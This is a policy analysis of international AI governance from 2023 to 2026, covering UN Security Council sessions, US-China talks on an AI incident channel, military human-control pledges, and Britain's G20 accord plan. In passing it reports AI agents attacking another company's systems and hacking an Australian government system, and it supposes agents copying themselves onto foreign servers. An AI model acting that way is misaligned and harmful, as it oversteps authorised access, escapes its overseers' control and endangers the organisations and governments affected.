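The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. The two expert speakers were Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi. Clark said that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone, and that sensible regulation would begin with the ability to test a system for a particular capability or flaw. Three years later, Altman and Amodei were asking for much the same.

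The 2026 session had more senior speakers than the 2023 one, and better evidence because the UN Security Council could discuss a real break-in instead of a forecast. In 2023, Russia's representative questioned whether AI belonged on the Council's agenda. That objection now looks weak, but the Council is no closer to acting. The United States and China can each veto any resolution, and the American position has hardened since Biden's representative spoke in favour of cooperation. António Guterres also called at the 2023 meeting for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in September 2026 ministers were still asking for negotiations to begin.

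### Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. Scientists and former officials had discussed similar limits in unofficial talks, and may have given the two leaders the idea. But the statement was easy to make because neither side gave anything up. The United States had already adopted the rule as policy in 2022, and no leader wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons without permission.

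The subject came up again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Scott Bessent led the American side. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials then announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met.

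Trump posted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" on the day of the meeting, adding, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Within hours, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). Xi had been using the phrase "under human control" for three years, so an adviser could have told Trump beforehand that it was China's position. Either nobody did, or Trump found it convenient to say otherwise. In both cases, the two leaders did not start from a shared understanding of the danger.

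The White House listed the results late the following night in *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House added that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

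China's version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same dialogue, subjects and channel, which is good evidence that the deal was real. But Xinhua calls the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement to rename it. This difference matters a little, because officials who may one day have to report an emergency to each other should at least agree on what the channel covers.

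It also had very little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

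Whether such a channel works depends on those details. If an American company's agents attack another American company, as in July, Washington may see no reason to call Beijing. If the agents copy themselves onto Chinese servers, a call within the hour could prevent a war. Other cases fall between these two, and a company would prefer to keep them quiet. In September, The News International carried a report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government system and that Australia, a US ally, had learned of it only months later. The channel also depends on the other government answering. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the balloon incident supports their view.

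If a briefing led to the channel, the most likely link is Bessent. Banks and officials had warned him in the spring about AI and payment systems, and Berkowitz reports that he focused on the channel in the talks before the summit. Players in RAND's exercises about rogue AI had also asked for a private line to China. OpenAI called for secure international channels too, but only in the week of the summit, when Bessent was already negotiating one.

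The rival explanation is that the presidents needed a result from the summit. They had made little progress on harder subjects, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Governments have set up hotlines since 1963, and they cost almost nothing. Bessent ran the talks with China, so he would have handled this one whatever he believed about AI. Both explanations are probably partly right. The need for a result explains why the two sides agreed on something, and the warnings of the spring and summer help explain why the agreement was about AI incidents.

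Bessent described his plans for the next exchange on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would have been the most useful step so far, because two governments that measure the same danger in the same way are much closer to agreeing on the facts. It could also be risky, because a rival can learn something about how to build dangerous hacking skills from a good test for them.

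Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That report does not mention comparing tests or progress on the channel. So the November exchange took place, at least between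 the presidents, but it is unclear whether specialists ever had the discussion Bessent had promised.

As described, the military agreement is much broader than the Lima statement, since it covers all major operations instead of only nuclear ones. But "major" is undefined, and a human who approves a list of targets in seconds would also count as taking part. The promise would be firmer in a joint written text than in a television interview. The American armed forces already had a policy requiring human judgment over the use of force, so this promise too may have required little change from the United States.

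In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He rightly saw no contradiction with the military agreement, since two rivals can rule out the outcome they both fear most and compete over everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But this approach doesn't reduce the risk that either country will lose control of a system it builds while competing.

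The two presidents disagreed more in their public speeches that day than in their private talks. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Both were addressing governments that might choose American or Chinese technology, with Trump promising them freedom and Xi promising safety. Neither speech reliably shows what its speaker would accept in a treaty.

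### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham wants to turn his principles on control, transparency, verification and beneficial use into a global accord during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain takes over after the group's leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are also due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text, and its declarations have no legal force. Britain will also have competition. The UN's Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, its last session under the current mandate. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 signatories, and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, has 24. Some officials and experts told Tanner and colleagues they worried that these last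 two would harden the division between the powers.

In Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed a non-binding set of AI principles that covered transparency, safety and accountability. It is hard to name anything that an AI company did differently as a result. Burnham could therefore get a signed text in 2027 and still change very little.

A promise of human control would be the easiest part to negotiate, because Xi has used the phrase for years and Trump has now accepted a version of it for military decisions. The promise would also be the least informative part, since governments can sign it without agreeing on what control requires.

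Incident reporting is more likely to be both acceptable and useful. The G7 has discussed it, the executives asked the Security Council for it, Trump's task force already requires prompt reports from American companies, and the United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other. Britain could try to extend that arrangement to the other members, most of which would otherwise learn about an incident from the news.

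An accord is most likely to fail over independent verification. Two countries that regard their unreleased models as strategic assets would have to let outsiders examine them, and perhaps the computers that run them. Each government would suspect the inspectors of working for the other. Burnham could settle for having each country's inspectors check its own companies, using common methods. That would be much weaker than international inspection, but better than promises that nobody checks.

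The G20 plan offers an unusually good chance to see whether advice reaches an international text. AISI intends to publish its proposals for standards before the Miami meeting, so anyone will be able to compare them with whatever the G20 leaders sign a year later. AISI's advice very likely mattered if the signed text includes its specific tests or reporting deadlines, but if the text keeps only the Osaka principles, British diplomats could have drafted it without AISI.
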